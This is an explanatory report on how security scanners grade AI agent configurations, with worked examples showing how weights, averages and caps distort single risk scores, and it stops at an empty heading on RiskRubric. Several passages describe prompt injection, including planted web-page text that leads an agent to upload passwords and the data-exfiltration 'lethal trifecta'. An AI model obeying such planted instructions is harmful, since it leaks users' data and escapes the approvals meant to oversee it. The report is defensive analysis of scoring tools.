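# Single risk scores for AI agent configurations, and what is lost when security findings are combined into one number

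## How findings about an agent's setup become one number

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. Its configuration determines what it may do, and consists of the files and settings that control its permissions, tools, connected servers, skills, hooks, memory and approval rules. Security teams now check these configurations with automated scanners, as they do source code and cloud accounts. Each finding a scanner reports describes one problem and usually has a severity label (low, medium, high or critical).

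Many scanners reduce their findings to a single score or letter grade, which a team can compare between agents and track across versions. The arithmetic is usually simple enough to do by hand. But two agents with the same score can have very different problems, and a score can improve while the most serious problem remains unfixed.

### The parts of an agent configuration

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its settings in detail. Its permission list holds three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it ask first, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. A rule can cover a single command or, like `Bash(*)`, every command the agent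 might run in the shell, the text interface through which programs control a computer.

An agent can also get tools from MCP servers, programs that offer them through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. A project declares its servers in `.mcp.json`, often with just a launch command such as `npx -y @example/mcp-server`, which fetches a package and runs it on the user's machine. If the command names no version, the package is "unpinned", and a later installation may run different code under the same name. Anthropic also warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose users to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in, for example, a web page or support ticket.

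A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, with a main file named `SKILL.md` and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill stored in a project overrides a bundled one of the same name, so a repository's own `code-review` skill replaces the one that ships with the product. A skill may also include a list of preapproved tools for its own use.

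Hooks run automatically at fixed points in a session, such as before every tool call. They can protect the user. One example from Anthropic blocks any shell command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. Hooks can also do harm, because they run code that nobody asked for at that moment. AgentShield, an open-source scanner for Claude Code setups, therefore reports both hooks that send data to outside addresses and setups that have no protective hooks.

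The configuration also includes standing instructions in files such as `CLAUDE.md` and the memory files that Anthropic says Claude Code keeps for each project.

Anthropic lists four settings files for Claude Code, which cover the organisation, the user, the shared project and the user's private settings for that project. If several of them contain permission lists, Claude Code merges the lists. A project file may leave out shell access that a developer's personal file adds, so checking the project file alone is not enough. Each time a developer answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code also saves a new allow rule in the private project file, which it keeps out of version control.

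In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories that each combine at least two kinds of agent component. The median setup had six components and the largest had 500. Skills appeared in 1,988 of the repositories and MCP configuration in 1,063.

### Why the same model can be riskier under other settings

Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that written instructions influence what Claude attempts but do not change what Claude Code allows. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to upload the user's passwords, and the model follows it. If an ask rule covers the command, Claude Code asks a person for approval, and that person can refuse. With the same model in `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips the prompt and the upload goes ahead. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated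 environments, such as containers, where the agent cannot cause damage.

*EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of security risks in agents that work inside a user's workspace, provides some experimental support for this. An AI judge rated each run from 0 (no dangerous behaviour) to 10 (a completed chain of harmful actions with major impact). Severity varied across combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Because the comparison swaps the whole harness, it cannot isolate the effect of one permission rule.

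The risk from one setting can also depend on the others. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment*, a security vendor's account of how it rates agents, gives the example of the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to confidential data, reads material from unvetted sources, and can send messages to the outside world. Any one of these abilities may be harmless, but when an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the unvetted material that makes the agent send them the data.

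### From scan to tracked score

Scoring starts with an inventory of the files that could affect the agent. Each client has its own formats, so a scanner has to support several. The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) parses nine formats of MCP configuration, and BouncerFox covers the instruction files of Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Problems in files the inventory misses don't affect the score. For instance, a scan of a shared repository will not find the allow rules in a developer's private settings file.

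The next step is detection, mostly by fixed rules. *Agent Audit* has seven rules dedicated to MCP configuration, which check for problems such as overly broad file system access, a server from an unverified source, or too many servers. A match shows that a declaration exists. The client and its version determine whether the declaration has any effect, and the deployment determines whether an agent ever uses it. Kapner and colleagues separate these three layers of evidence, and their scan addresses only the first.

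Teams can also suppress findings they have decided to accept, which raises the grade without changing the agent. Signal Sentinel's *SignalSentinel.Scanner* counters this by printing the grade the setup would get without the suppressions.

Each finding needs a severity label. Lakera bases the label on four factors: the damage if someone exploits the problem, how many other conditions must be met first, whether a control such as human approval could still prevent it, and how certain the finding is. The labels form an ordinal scale, which means that high is worse than medium but not by any defined amount.

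To calculate with such labels, a designer has to set the distances between them by giving each finding a weight, the number that fixes how much it counts towards the total. If a high finding counts for 15 points and a medium one for 5, the designer has judged that three medium findings are as bad as one high finding. Such judgements can change the score considerably. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) ran one scoring method under different sets of severity weights. Under the aggressive set, a single critical finding put an asset well above the medium range. The baseline set still gave critical findings a strong effect but let repeated medium and high findings add up gradually.

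The scanner then combines the weighted findings into a total, which it usually converts to a band or a letter. These are easier to read than the total but less precise. If a B covers 80 to 89, a rise from 79 to 80 changes the letter, but a rise from 80 to 89 does not.

Finally, the scanner runs again on the next version of the agent, and the team compares the results. The comparison is valid only if the scoring method has stayed the same. Version 0.3.0 of the scanner rigscore introduced new weights, and headlessmode reported that they gave 60 of the 100 points to checks not found in other security tools. An unchanged setup could therefore get a different score after the update.

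### Ways of combining findings

Most scores use one of four methods, or a mixture of them:

- Subtraction starts at 100 and takes off a penalty for each finding.
- An average scores several areas separately and takes the mean.
- A weighted sum multiplies the score on each dimension by a weight and adds the results.
- A worst-value rule sets the total to the most severe finding and ignores the rest.

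Subtracting from 100 produces a safety grade, where higher is safer. Other methods often produce a risk score, where higher is riskier, although "risk score" is also the general name for both. For example, the Skill Agentic Risk Score in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) is a weighted sum from 0 to 10, and a skill that scores 7 or more counts as malicious. The direction determines whether a passing threshold is a maximum or a minimum. The setting `fail_above: 60` makes 60 a maximum in ag-scan, a tool that checks code changes and reports a risk score, but 60 would be a minimum on a safety grade.

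Subtraction, averages and weighted sums all allow compensation, meaning that a good value in one place can offset a bad one in another. *SkillTester* (2026) averages the pass rates from three groups of security tests, which cover abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data. Suppose a skill passes every test in the first two groups but only 40 per cent of the tests on sensitive data. Its average is 80, which at the default threshold is the lowest score labelled "Caution" rather than "Risky".

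Designers can limit compensation with a cap, a rule that overrides the total. A typical cap gives the lowest grade to any agent with a critical finding. *SkillTester* has a similar rule, which gives the label "Pass" only to an average of exactly 100, so a single failed test rules it out. A worst-value rule allows no compensation, but it gives the same result to an agent with one high-severity finding and an agent with twenty.

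### A running example

An agent might have six findings. Unrestricted shell access is rated high. An unpinned MCP package and permission to send outbound email without approval are both rated medium. The other three are rated low and concern housekeeping, such as unused tools.

Such a setup is realistic. Kapner and colleagues found an unpinned package in 24.5 per cent of the repositories with MCP configuration that they examined, and broad permission to execute commands in the settings of 2.5 per cent of all setups.

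With penalties of 15, 5 and 1 points, the values that MCP Scanner's *Everything we look for, in one table* publishes for high, medium and low findings, the agent scores

100 − 15 − (2 × 5) − (3 × 1) = 72.

That score is a C on MCP Scanner's bands. If the team then fixes everything except the shell access, only the 15 points for the high finding are subtracted and the score rises to 85, even though the agent can still run any command on the machine. An 85 is a B, which the published scale describes as "Good — minor issues, fix before production."

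If the team had instead fixed the shell finding and left the other five alone, the score would have been 87. The formula therefore rewards both courses almost equally, so a team that wants a better grade has an incentive to take the easier one. Deleting an unused tool takes a minute, while narrowing shell access requires working out which commands the agent needs for its job.

Even 85 is too high, because the findings depend on each other. Anthropic notes, in discussing its rules for web access, that an agent with shell access can still use programs such as `curl` to reach any web address. Requiring approval for email therefore doesn't stop the agent from sending data out through the shell. Even if the package is pinned, the agent can use an unrestricted shell to install others, pinned or not. As long as the shell stays unrestricted, these two repairs are worth less than the ten points the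 formula gives them. The formula can't account for this because each finding's penalty is the same whatever else is on the list. Lakera takes the opposite approach with the rule "Combinations escalate; scores do not sum", under which several conditions that are low or medium individually can combine into a critical finding.

The choice of label matters at least as much. AgentShield's published sample report labels the rule `Bash(*)` a critical finding, and MCP Scanner deducts 40 points for a critical finding. With that label and penalty, the same unchanged agent scores 47 instead of 72, which is an F. After the repairs it scores 60, a D.

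Neither label accounts for where the agent runs. Kapner and colleagues note that a finding's practical priority depends on factors such as sandboxing, available credentials and overriding policies. Unrestricted shell access is a small problem in a sealed container that holds no secrets, but a severe one on an administrator's laptop.

### Who uses the number, and why they want one

Developers use scores as a release gate, a check that blocks a new version when its score is too poor. In rigscore, the `--fail-under` option sets the lowest acceptable score, which is 70 by default according to headlessmode. A gate at 70 would pass the example agent both before the repairs, when it scores 72, and after them, when it scores 85. A gate at 80 would block it before the repairs and pass it afterward, even though it still has shell access.

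Thresholds of this kind also transfer poorly between projects. Rigscore's developers run it on their own code, which gets 35 points and an F, largely because 10 of the 19 checks do not apply to that type of project. They have set their own threshold at 30.

A gate can pass or fail an agent without a total score. A DZone tutorial describes a skill review by the Tessl tool in which `--fail-on high` makes any high or critical finding a failure. Such a gate would stop both versions of the example agent. AgentShield computes a letter grade, but its automated GitHub check passes or fails based on severity. AgentGate records the tools exposed to an agent in an approved version and fails the build on any change from that baseline, without using severity at this step.

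Security teams also want the number so they can rank agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates risk scores for a simulated inventory of 17 agents, many of them doing financial work, and sorts them into tiers. An agent that orchestrates trades scores 35.2, while one that retrieves internal data scores 1.8. The formula caps the points for tools at 20, because one agent with 60 read-only tools would otherwise have received 30 points for its tools alone.

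Managers like a single score because they can follow its trend. They are responsible for agents whose findings they will never read, and they can use a rise or fall in the score to decide whether to ask questions.

There is a reasonable case for a single number. AgentShield's sample report lists 73 findings, 19 of them critical, from six files in one developer's setup. A company with a hundred agents cannot discuss every finding before it decides where to begin. Without a score, the order of work may depend on which scan came in last or which team complained most. A published formula at least lets people see the weights and object to them. A score also makes change easier to see, because comparing two numbers is faster than comparing two long lists of findings from successive months.

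For many decisions the number does not have to be exact. In the *Recursive Governance* inventory, the trading agent is higher than the data retriever on every component, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order. When agents have similar scores, their order can depend on the formula. The agent that aggregates portfolio risk has a score of 31.8, and the one that reports on capital has a score of 29.0. The published figures fit a formula that multiplies two of the components, and if it added them instead, the capital reporter would score slightly higher. A score is therefore enough to decide which of several very different agents to look at first, but it gives much weaker grounds for choosing between similar agents or declaring an agent safe to release. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which scores agents by the authority they hold, recommends its score for triage and for detecting change,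 and advises against treating it as an automated certification.

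## AgentShield and SkillSpector: adding up points per finding

The simplest scores assign points to each finding and add them up. AgentShield uses points to grade the safety of a Claude Code setup, and NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* uses them to score the risk of a skill before somebody installs it. Both tools are open source, and their makers chose the formulas themselves.

### AgentShield's five category scores

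Affaan Mustafa's *ecc-agentshield*, the package that installs AgentShield, came out of a hackathon in February 2026. Version 1.4.0, from March, has 102 rules: 10 for secrets, 10 for permissions, 34 for hooks, 23 for MCP servers and 25 for agent definitions and instructions. The tool scores each of these five categories from 0 to 100 and also prints an overall score and letter grade. According to *security scan*, a guide to running the tool, an A starts at 90, a B at 75, a C at 60 and a D at 40, and anything lower is an F.

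The README for that version does not list how many points AgentShield deducts for a finding of each severity, so a user has to look up the penalties in the source file `score.ts`. It also does not explain how the five category scores combine, but AgentShield appears to weight them equally. Claude Code Guide's *Security Scanning for Claude Code Configurations* shows a scan from March 2026 that scored 100 for secrets, 13 for permissions, 0 for hooks, 85 for MCP servers and 81 for agents. The overall score was 56, a D, and the mean of the five category scores is 55.8.

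If it does, each category accounts for up to 20 points of the total, whether it has 10 rules or 34. A setup with the worst possible permissions and nothing else wrong would score 80, which is a B, described as "Minor issues". In the published scan, the perfect score for secrets contributes 20 of the 56 points, but having no exposed secrets doesn't fix the broad allow rules and missing deny list that pulled permissions down to 13. Claude Code Guide advises fixing any score below 25 immediately and any score between 50 and 75 within the month. By that standard, two of the five categories need immediate work, but the overall score falls in the range to fix within the month.

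By May 2026, AgentShield also adjusted the points according to the type of file containing the problem. Findings in templates and documentation count for a quarter of their normal weight, those in plugin manifests for half, and those in optional local settings for three quarters. It deducts at most 10 points per category for any one template file. Without these adjustments, a repository that collects example configurations could fail because of dozens of risky settings that no agent uses. Secrets keep their full weight in every type of file, because a real API key is leaked even if it appears in an example.

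The discount makes less sense for `settings.local.json`, the private project file that collects a developer's saved approvals. Claude Code applies these approvals on the developer's machine like any other rules, but a finding about one of them counts for a quarter less.

### SkillSpector's risk points

SkillSpector looks for 64 patterns in a skill's text and code, and a language model can then review the matches. NVIDIA's published rule adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high, 10 for each medium and 5 for each low. It applies a 1.3 multiplier for executable scripts and caps the score at 100. A score up to 20 gets the recommendation "SAFE", one from 21 to 50 gets "CAUTION", and anything above that gets "DO NOT INSTALL".

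With these numbers, a skill with only low findings can score higher than one with a critical finding. A single critical finding in a skill without scripts scores 50, so the recommendation is only "CAUTION". One critical pattern is text that instructs the agent to do something physically harmful, which needs no script. Eleven low findings, which could all be dependencies without a fixed version, score 55 and get "DO NOT INSTALL".

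NVIDIA's own release advice avoids the problem because it doesn't use the total score. *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends blocking a release over any critical or high finding until someone fixes or formally accepts that finding.

SkillSpector's reports show a confidence percentage beside each finding, but the published rule makes no use of it. The sample report in the README doesn't match the rule either. It shows two high findings in a Python script, with confidences of 94 and 89 per cent, and a total of 78. The rule gives

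(25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65.

Multiplying each finding's points by its confidence would lower the result to about 59, so confidence cannot explain the gap. The sample also labels "External Transmission" as high, although NVIDIA rates it medium in its list of patterns. With the medium label, the total would be 45.5, and a skill that collects API keys and sends them to an outside server would get "CAUTION". The code may do something the published rule leaves out, or the sample may be out of date.

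### Reading a score in the wrong direction

AgentShield and SkillSpector both print scores out of 100, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether a high score is good or bad. A score of 85 is a B in AgentShield but falls in SkillSpector's "CRITICAL" band.

AgentShield's optional deep analysis, in which three instances of a Claude model attack, defend and audit a setup, makes it easier to confuse the two tools' scales. AgentShield's sample output shows "Risk Level: CRITICAL" and, just below it, a score of 15 out of 100. A reader who knows SkillSpector could mistake that for a low risk score, because a 15 counts as safe in SkillSpector.

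A release gate that requires a score of at least 70 would work for AgentShield, but with SkillSpector it would pass the worst skills and block the clean ones. Subtracting SkillSpector's score from 100 would make higher scores better in both tools, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable because the tools assign different numbers of points to the same finding.

### A revision that took 93 to 49

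The MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS) gives MCP servers a safety score from 0 to 100. Its makers revised the formula because they thought the old scores were too high. According to *MSSS Scoring System v2.0*, a server with two high findings scored about 93 under version 1.0 and scores about 49 under version 2.0. A team tracking an unchanged server with those findings would have seen its score drop by about 44 points on the day of the update.

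Version 1.0 charged 5 points for a high finding and 10 for a critical one, and limited how much each category of problem could cost. Version 2.0 charges 15 and 25, drops the category limits, and then multiplies whatever is left:

score = max(0, 100 − total penalties) × multiplier.

The multiplier starts at 1. If there are no critical findings, it falls by 0.15 for each high finding until it reaches 0.45. One critical finding sets it to 0.50, two set it to 0.35, and three or more set it to 0.25. Two high findings therefore give

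(100 − 2 × 15) × 0.70 = 49.

The larger penalties alone would have lowered the score to 70, and the multiplier removes another 21 points. The makers describe this as compounding, but each additional high-severity finding removes fewer points than the one before. The first removes about 28, the second 23 and the third 19.

The complaint about the old formula is reasonable, since 93 looks almost perfect for a server with two serious problems. But *MSSS Scoring System v2.0* calls the new result "accurate" without comparing either number with attacks, incidents or expert ratings. Its stated aim is to align the score with the standard's compliance levels, and the two still fit poorly. Level 1 requires a score of 60 and allows up to three high findings, but three high findings bring the multiplier down to 0.55, which limits the score to 55. A server with three high findings therefore cannot reach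 Level 1.

### The example agent under each formula

The example agent from the previous section has one high finding (unrestricted shell access), two medium findings and three low ones. With MCP Scanner's penalties it scored 72, and its score rose to 85 when the team fixed every finding except the shell access.

Drako, another scanner for agents, uses the same letter bands as AgentShield but deducts 15, 8, 3 and 1 points for critical, high, medium and low findings. The table below applies its formula and the others to the example. SkillSpector rates skills and MSSS rates servers, so the figures compare the arithmetic and do not predict what each product would report. The AgentShield row assumes that the five categories are weighted equally and uses MCP Scanner's penalties.

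| Formula | All six findings | Only the shell finding left | Only the shell finding fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drako | 83 (B) | 92 (A) | 91 (A) |
| MSSS v2.0 | 61.2 (Level 1) | 72.25 (Level 1) | 87 (Level 2) |
| SkillSpector (higher is riskier) | 60 (DO NOT INSTALL) | 25 (CAUTION) | 35 (CAUTION) |
| AgentShield, with borrowed penalties | 94.4 (A) | 97 (A) | 97.4 (A) |

The same six findings earn an A from one formula and "DO NOT INSTALL" from another. The average stays high because it divides every penalty by five, so unrestricted shell access lowers it by only three points. Drako's formula gives an A to an agent that can still run any command on the machine.

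Under Drako and SkillSpector, the team gains more by fixing the five lesser problems than by fixing the shell. Under MSSS, fixing the shell adds almost 26 points, because the multiplier returns to 1, while fixing the other five problems adds 11 in total. Giving more credit for the more serious repair is an advantage of the multiplier, whatever one thinks of its exact numbers.

When the shell finding is rated critical, as in AgentShield, MSSS gives the agent 31 before the five repairs and 37.5 after them, which are both Level 0. Drako gives it 76 before and 85 after, which are both Bs.

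### How the makers chose the weights

The tools differ most in how much more weight they give a critical finding than a low one. One critical finding counts as much as 40 low ones under MCP Scanner's penalties, 25 under MSSS, 15 under Drako and 10 under SkillSpector. *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, ramimac.me's comparison of eight scanners, ranks skills by weighting findings 4, 3, 2 and 1 from critical to low, so one critical finding counts as much as four low ones.

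Different penalties can give the same findings very different scores. xrails' *Open-source AI agent guardrails linter* shows a deliberately vulnerable Claude Code setup with four high-severity findings and one medium. xrails scores it 10, an F. MCP Scanner's penalties would give the same list 35, and Drako's would give it 65, a C.

AgentShield, SkillSpector and MSSS report no tests of their severity weights against data. AgentShield comes with 912 automated tests and a collection of sample attacks, but the attacks check whether its rules still detect them and cannot show how many points to deduct for a detection.

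SkillSpector comes closest to having an empirical argument. NVIDIA cites *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42,447 skills that found vulnerabilities 2.12 times as often in skills with executable scripts. This is a good reason to examine scripts more closely, but it doesn't lead to a multiplier of 1.3. The multiplier may also count the same fact twice, because a scanner that detects the extra vulnerabilities has already added points for each one.

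### The floor at zero and the cost of being large

A score that starts at 100 and loses points for each finding soon reaches 0. AgentShield's sample report shows all five categories at 0, with 19 critical, 29 high, 15 medium, 4 low and 6 informational findings. Applying MCP Scanner's penalties to all but the informational findings would deduct 1,274 points from a single score. The team could fix all 19 critical findings and still have 514 points of deductions, so the score would stay at 0 and a manager tracking it would conclude that nothing had happened. The score would also stay at 0 if new problems appeared.

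SkillSpector has the same problem at the top of its scale, where two critical findings bring the score to 100 and a third adds nothing. Scoring categories separately doesn't remove the floor, because each category can still reach 0. In the scan that Claude Code Guide published, hooks already scored 0, so a new hook that gave an attacker remote control of the machine would have left the overall score of 56 unchanged.

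Large setups reach a score of 0 sooner because they have more places for a scanner to find something. If every component had one low finding worth one point, the median setup in Kapner and colleagues' scan, with six components, would score 94, and the largest, with 500, would score 0. Part of that difference is fair, since each extra component gives an attacker another way in. But 500 missing descriptions are hardly 500 separate dangers, and they should not lower the score more than one unrestricted shell does.

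Some designers limit the total deduction. Drako deducts at most 60 points for the critical findings in a category, so the fifth doesn't lower the score. A setup whose problems are all critical and all in one category therefore can't score below 40, which is a D. The limit stops one category from dominating the grade, but it also prevents some very bad setups from getting an F.

In the formula from Guardmap's *Scoring reference*, each further finding of the same severity lowers the score by three quarters as much as the one before, until the total for that severity reaches a limit. The first critical finding takes off 18 points, the second 13.5 and the third about 10. Critical findings together can take off no more than 42 points, so the fourth takes off less than half a point, and critical findings alone can't bring a setup's score below 58.

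Another remedy is to divide deductions by size. Praetorian's *How Your Internet Perimeter Score and Grade Are Calculated* describes a score for a company's internet-facing systems. Deductions divided by the number of systems account for 40 per cent of the score, and the ten most severe findings account for the other 60 per cent, regardless of size. An agent scanner could divide by the number of components in the same way. Adding harmless skills would then improve the first part of the score but not the second.

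### Caps as a reply to compensation

The limits in Drako and Guardmap keep a bad score from getting worse. A cap keeps a good score from hiding a serious problem.

SpiderRating's *How We Score MCP Servers* shows why a designer might want a rule that overrides the total score. SpiderRating combines a server's security with the quality of its tool descriptions and the health of the project behind it. Its published explanation gives security a weight of 35 per cent in one place and 40 per cent in another. With either weight, a server that scored 0 for security and 10 for everything else would still score at least 6 out of 10 overall. SpiderRating gives an F to any server with a critical security issue, whatever its total, because "no amount of good descriptions can compensate for a backdoor in the code".

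Nethermind's *How Your Security Scan Score is Calculated*, which is about a code-auditing tool, extends the idea to every severity. The worst open finding sets the score's range: 10 to 69 for a high finding, 70 to 89 for a medium and 90 to 99 for a low. Further findings lower the score only within that range. On this scale, the example agent could not score above 69 until the team fixed its shell access, however many minor findings it fixed first.

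MSSS version 1.0 already had something similar in its compliance levels. The server with two high findings scored 93, which would have been enough for the top level, but those findings held it at Level 1, so anyone who read the level as well as the score was warned. In version 2.0 the limits on findings no longer matter, because a server that breaks one always scores too low for that level.

A cap makes the outcome depend heavily on one label. Suppose a scanner gives an F for any critical finding. If it labels `Bash(*)` critical, as AgentShield does, the example agent gets an F until someone fixes that rule. If it labels the same rule high, as xrails does, the cap doesn't apply. A false alarm can also trigger the cap. NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87 per cent after the language model's review, which means roughly one in eight reported findings is wrong.

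### When confidence enters the sum

A scanner can report a trivial problem with high confidence or a disastrous one with low confidence, so confidence and severity should be treated separately. Some formulas still combine them. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that detects what an MCP server can do, such as run commands or write files. The scanner's risk score is a weighted sum of the detectors' confidence that each capability exists.

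The researchers tested the scanner on a malicious tool they had written, which could run commands, read and write files, and use the network. The scanner found all of these capabilities, with confidences between 0.65 and 0.85, and scored the tool 42.5 out of 100, which counts as medium risk. A tool with milder capabilities and clearer evidence could get the same score.

Better evidence also raises the score, even when the server stays the same. One deliberately vulnerable server scored 29.0 when the scanner only read its code and 48.5 when the scanner ran it in a sandbox. Seven vulnerable JavaScript servers scored 0.0 from code reading, which cannot analyse that language, and between 60.7 and 65.3 in the sandbox. Someone who saw only the zeros might have thought those servers were the safest. Huang and colleagues measured how often the scanner detects capabilities, but did not test whether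 servers with higher scores do more harm.

MSSS also mixes the two. A critical finding normally subtracts 25 points, but only 10 if the scanner has low confidence in it. The multiplier doesn't take confidence into account, however, so this one finding still halves the remaining 90 points, leaving a score of 45. A more severe label can even improve the score. Four high-severity findings with low confidence give a score of 34.2, and relabeling one of them as critical raises it to 36.

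Multiplying severity by confidence gives the expected loss, a sensible way to order a queue, if severity is a measured amount of damage and confidence is a tested probability. In these scanners, severity is an ordinal label with points attached, and the makers do not show that a confidence of 0.7 means the scanner is right seven times in ten.

Aguara's *confidence scoring* keeps risk and confidence separate. In its worked examples, a possible prompt injection inside a block of sample code has a risk score of 42.5 and a confidence of 0.56. A path from a tool that reads private data to one that writes publicly has a risk score of 35 and a confidence of 0.90. Multiplying risk by confidence would give about 24 and 31.5, which would reverse their order. With both numbers, a reviewer can see that the possible injection needs checking and the data path probably needs fixing.

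## Scores built from averages: Palo Alto Networks, SARS and RiskRubric

Adding up points gives a score for one agent. Companies also want one number for a group of agents or for several kinds of risk, and designers usually get it by averaging. An average stays on the same scale however many items go into it, but safe items offset a dangerous one.

### Palo Alto Networks' points and bands

The security company Palo Alto Networks sells SaaS Agent Security, which scans the agents a business runs on online platforms. According to the company's *Risk Severity Calculations*, each agent gets 100 points for a critical risk, 50 for a high, 25 for a medium and 10 for a low. An agent is rated Low risk if its total is below 25, Medium from 25 to 74, High from 75 to 149, and Critical at 150 or more.

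An agent with one critical risk is therefore rated High, not Critical. Two of the 13 risk types in Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Recommendations* are critical: no authentication, and a system prompt that instructs the agent to do harm. An agent whose only risk is a harmful system prompt scores 100. An agent with three high risks, such as no audit log, no masking of sensitive data, and an expired credential that stops the scanner from accessing a connected application, scores 150. The second agent ranks higher, even though Palo Alto Networks advises disabling the first one immediately.

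With these point values, the example agent from the earlier sections (one high finding for its unrestricted shell, two medium and three low) scores 130, which is High. If the team fixes everything except the shell, the score falls to 50, which is Medium. If the team fixes only the shell, the most serious finding, the score falls to 80, which is still High.

### One dangerous sub-agent among ten

Some agents hand parts of their work to sub-agents. The score of such a parent agent is

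parent score = parent's own points + mean of the sub-agents' scores.

In one of the documentation's examples, a parent with 80 points has two sub-agents at 80 and 90. Its score is 80 plus their average of 85, or 165, which is Critical. In another, a parent with 25 points has ten sub-agents that average 30, so it scores 55, which is Medium.

Nine sub-agents at 10 and one at 210 also average 30. A sub-agent with no authentication, a harmful system prompt and a scanning error could reach 210. That is far into the Critical band, but its parent would still be rated Medium. The table shows the effect on a parent with 25 points of its own.

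| Sub-agents | Mean | Parent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that average 30, all similar | 30 | 55 (Medium) |
| Nine at 10, one at 210 | 30 | 55 (Medium) |
| One at 210 | 210 | 235 (Critical) |
| One at 210, one at 0 | 105 | 130 (High) |
| One at 210, four at 0 | 42 | 67 (Medium) |

Adding four harmless sub-agents lowers the parent's rating from Critical to Medium, even though the dangerous sub-agent is unchanged and an attacker needs only that one. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Posture and Risk* (2026), an article from another vendor, points out that an agent with few permissions can obtain data through one with broad permissions, even if neither looks misconfigured.

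Adding the sub-agents' scores instead would make every large group Critical, because ten sub-agents at 30 would push any parent past 150. Using the highest sub-agent score avoids both problems. The parent with ten similar sub-agents would score about 55, and every parent in the table with the dangerous sub-agent would score 235.

### A platform score that can improve when agents get worse

Palo Alto Networks corrects for dilution when it scores a whole platform. It multiplies each agent's score by a weight (64 for a Critical agent, 16 for High, 4 for Medium and 1 for Low) and divides the total by the sum of the weights. For one agent at 200 and nine at 10, the weighted average is about 177, which is Critical, while an ordinary mean would be 29, which is Medium. The same weights would have given the parent of the ten sub-agents above a score of about 210 instead of 55.

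Enough low-risk agents can still drown out the critical ones. One documented example has two critical agents that average 180 and 300 low-risk agents at 10. The documentation gives the result as 141.6, or High, but its arithmetic is wrong. The stated formula gives

(2 × 180 × 64 + 300 × 10 × 1) / (2 × 64 + 300 × 1) = 26,040 / 428 ≈ 60.8,

which is Medium.

The weights can also lower a platform's score when some of its agents become riskier and none becomes safer. A platform with one agent at 200 and three at 50 scores 13,400 / 76, or about 176, which is Critical. If each of the three then acquires a new medium risk and rises to 75, it becomes High and its weight goes from 4 to 16. The extra weight pulls the average more strongly towards their scores, and the platform's score falls to 16,400 / 112, or about 146, which is High.

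### SARS: five dimensions and a low ceiling for each

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), from *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, averages kinds of risk instead of agents. A language model acts as judge and rates a skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) is how easily planted text can redirect the skill.
- Data gravity (DG) is how sensitive the data within its reach is.
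- Action irreversibility (AI) is how hard its effects are to undo.
- Blast radius (BR) is how many people or systems a successful attack would affect.
- Chain amplification (CA) is how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others.

The score is

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7.

A skill with a 3 on every dimension has a weighted sum of 27, so dividing by 2.7 makes the maximum 10. Scores up to 3.9 are "Benign", 4.0 to 6.9 "Suspicious", and 7.0 or more "Malicious".

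A skill that scores 3 on one dimension and 0 on the rest gets at most 6 / 2.7, or 2.2, so no single dimension can lift a skill out of Benign. Even two may not be enough. A 3 for instruction fidelity risk means that user text goes straight into the agent's instructions with no filtering, and a 3 for data gravity means that the skill can reach things like private keys or health records. A skill with both, and 0 on the rest, scores 10.5 / 2.7, or 3.9, which is still Benign.

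By comparison, a skill rated 2 for both instruction fidelity risk and chain amplification, 1 for both data gravity and irreversibility, and 0 for blast radius scores 4.1 and counts as Suspicious, even though it handles only non-sensitive internal data and its actions have a clear undo path. In practice the ratings tend to rise together, which makes the worst cases less likely. If a judge gave the first skill even a 1 for chain amplification, its score would rise to 4.6.

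The paper gives data gravity and irreversibility lower weights because they amplify the impact of an attack but don't provide a way in. That is a reasonable account of the risk, but factors that amplify impact should be multiplied with the others, and this score adds them. Access to private keys therefore adds 1.7 points whether or not anybody can hijack the skill.

The researchers tested SkillVetBench, the system that includes the score, on 78 confirmed malicious skills and 22 benign ones from ClawHub, a public skill registry. They report that it flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the benign ones. Only six of the 78 received the verdict "Malicious", because that verdict also requires a sandbox run that confirms harmful behaviour.

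As a rough check, applying the formula to the paper's mean ratings for each category gives a score of 1.7 for the benign skills and 5.1 to 6.6 for the seven categories of malicious skills. The threshold of 4 falls between the benign and malicious averages, but no malicious category reaches an average of 7. The choice of weights hardly affects these results, since equal weights would give 1.6 for the benign skills and 5.0 to 6.6 for the malicious categories. None of the paper's four research questions tests other weights.

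The choice of judge matters much more. When the researchers ran four language models on the same set of skills, the mean SARS ranged from 1.7 to 5.6, and the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure seems to conflict with the claim of no false alarms. If these were the same 100 skills, that model must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones. The researchers recommend combining several judges, which seems wise because changing the judge could triple a team's average score.

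### RiskRubric's new weights

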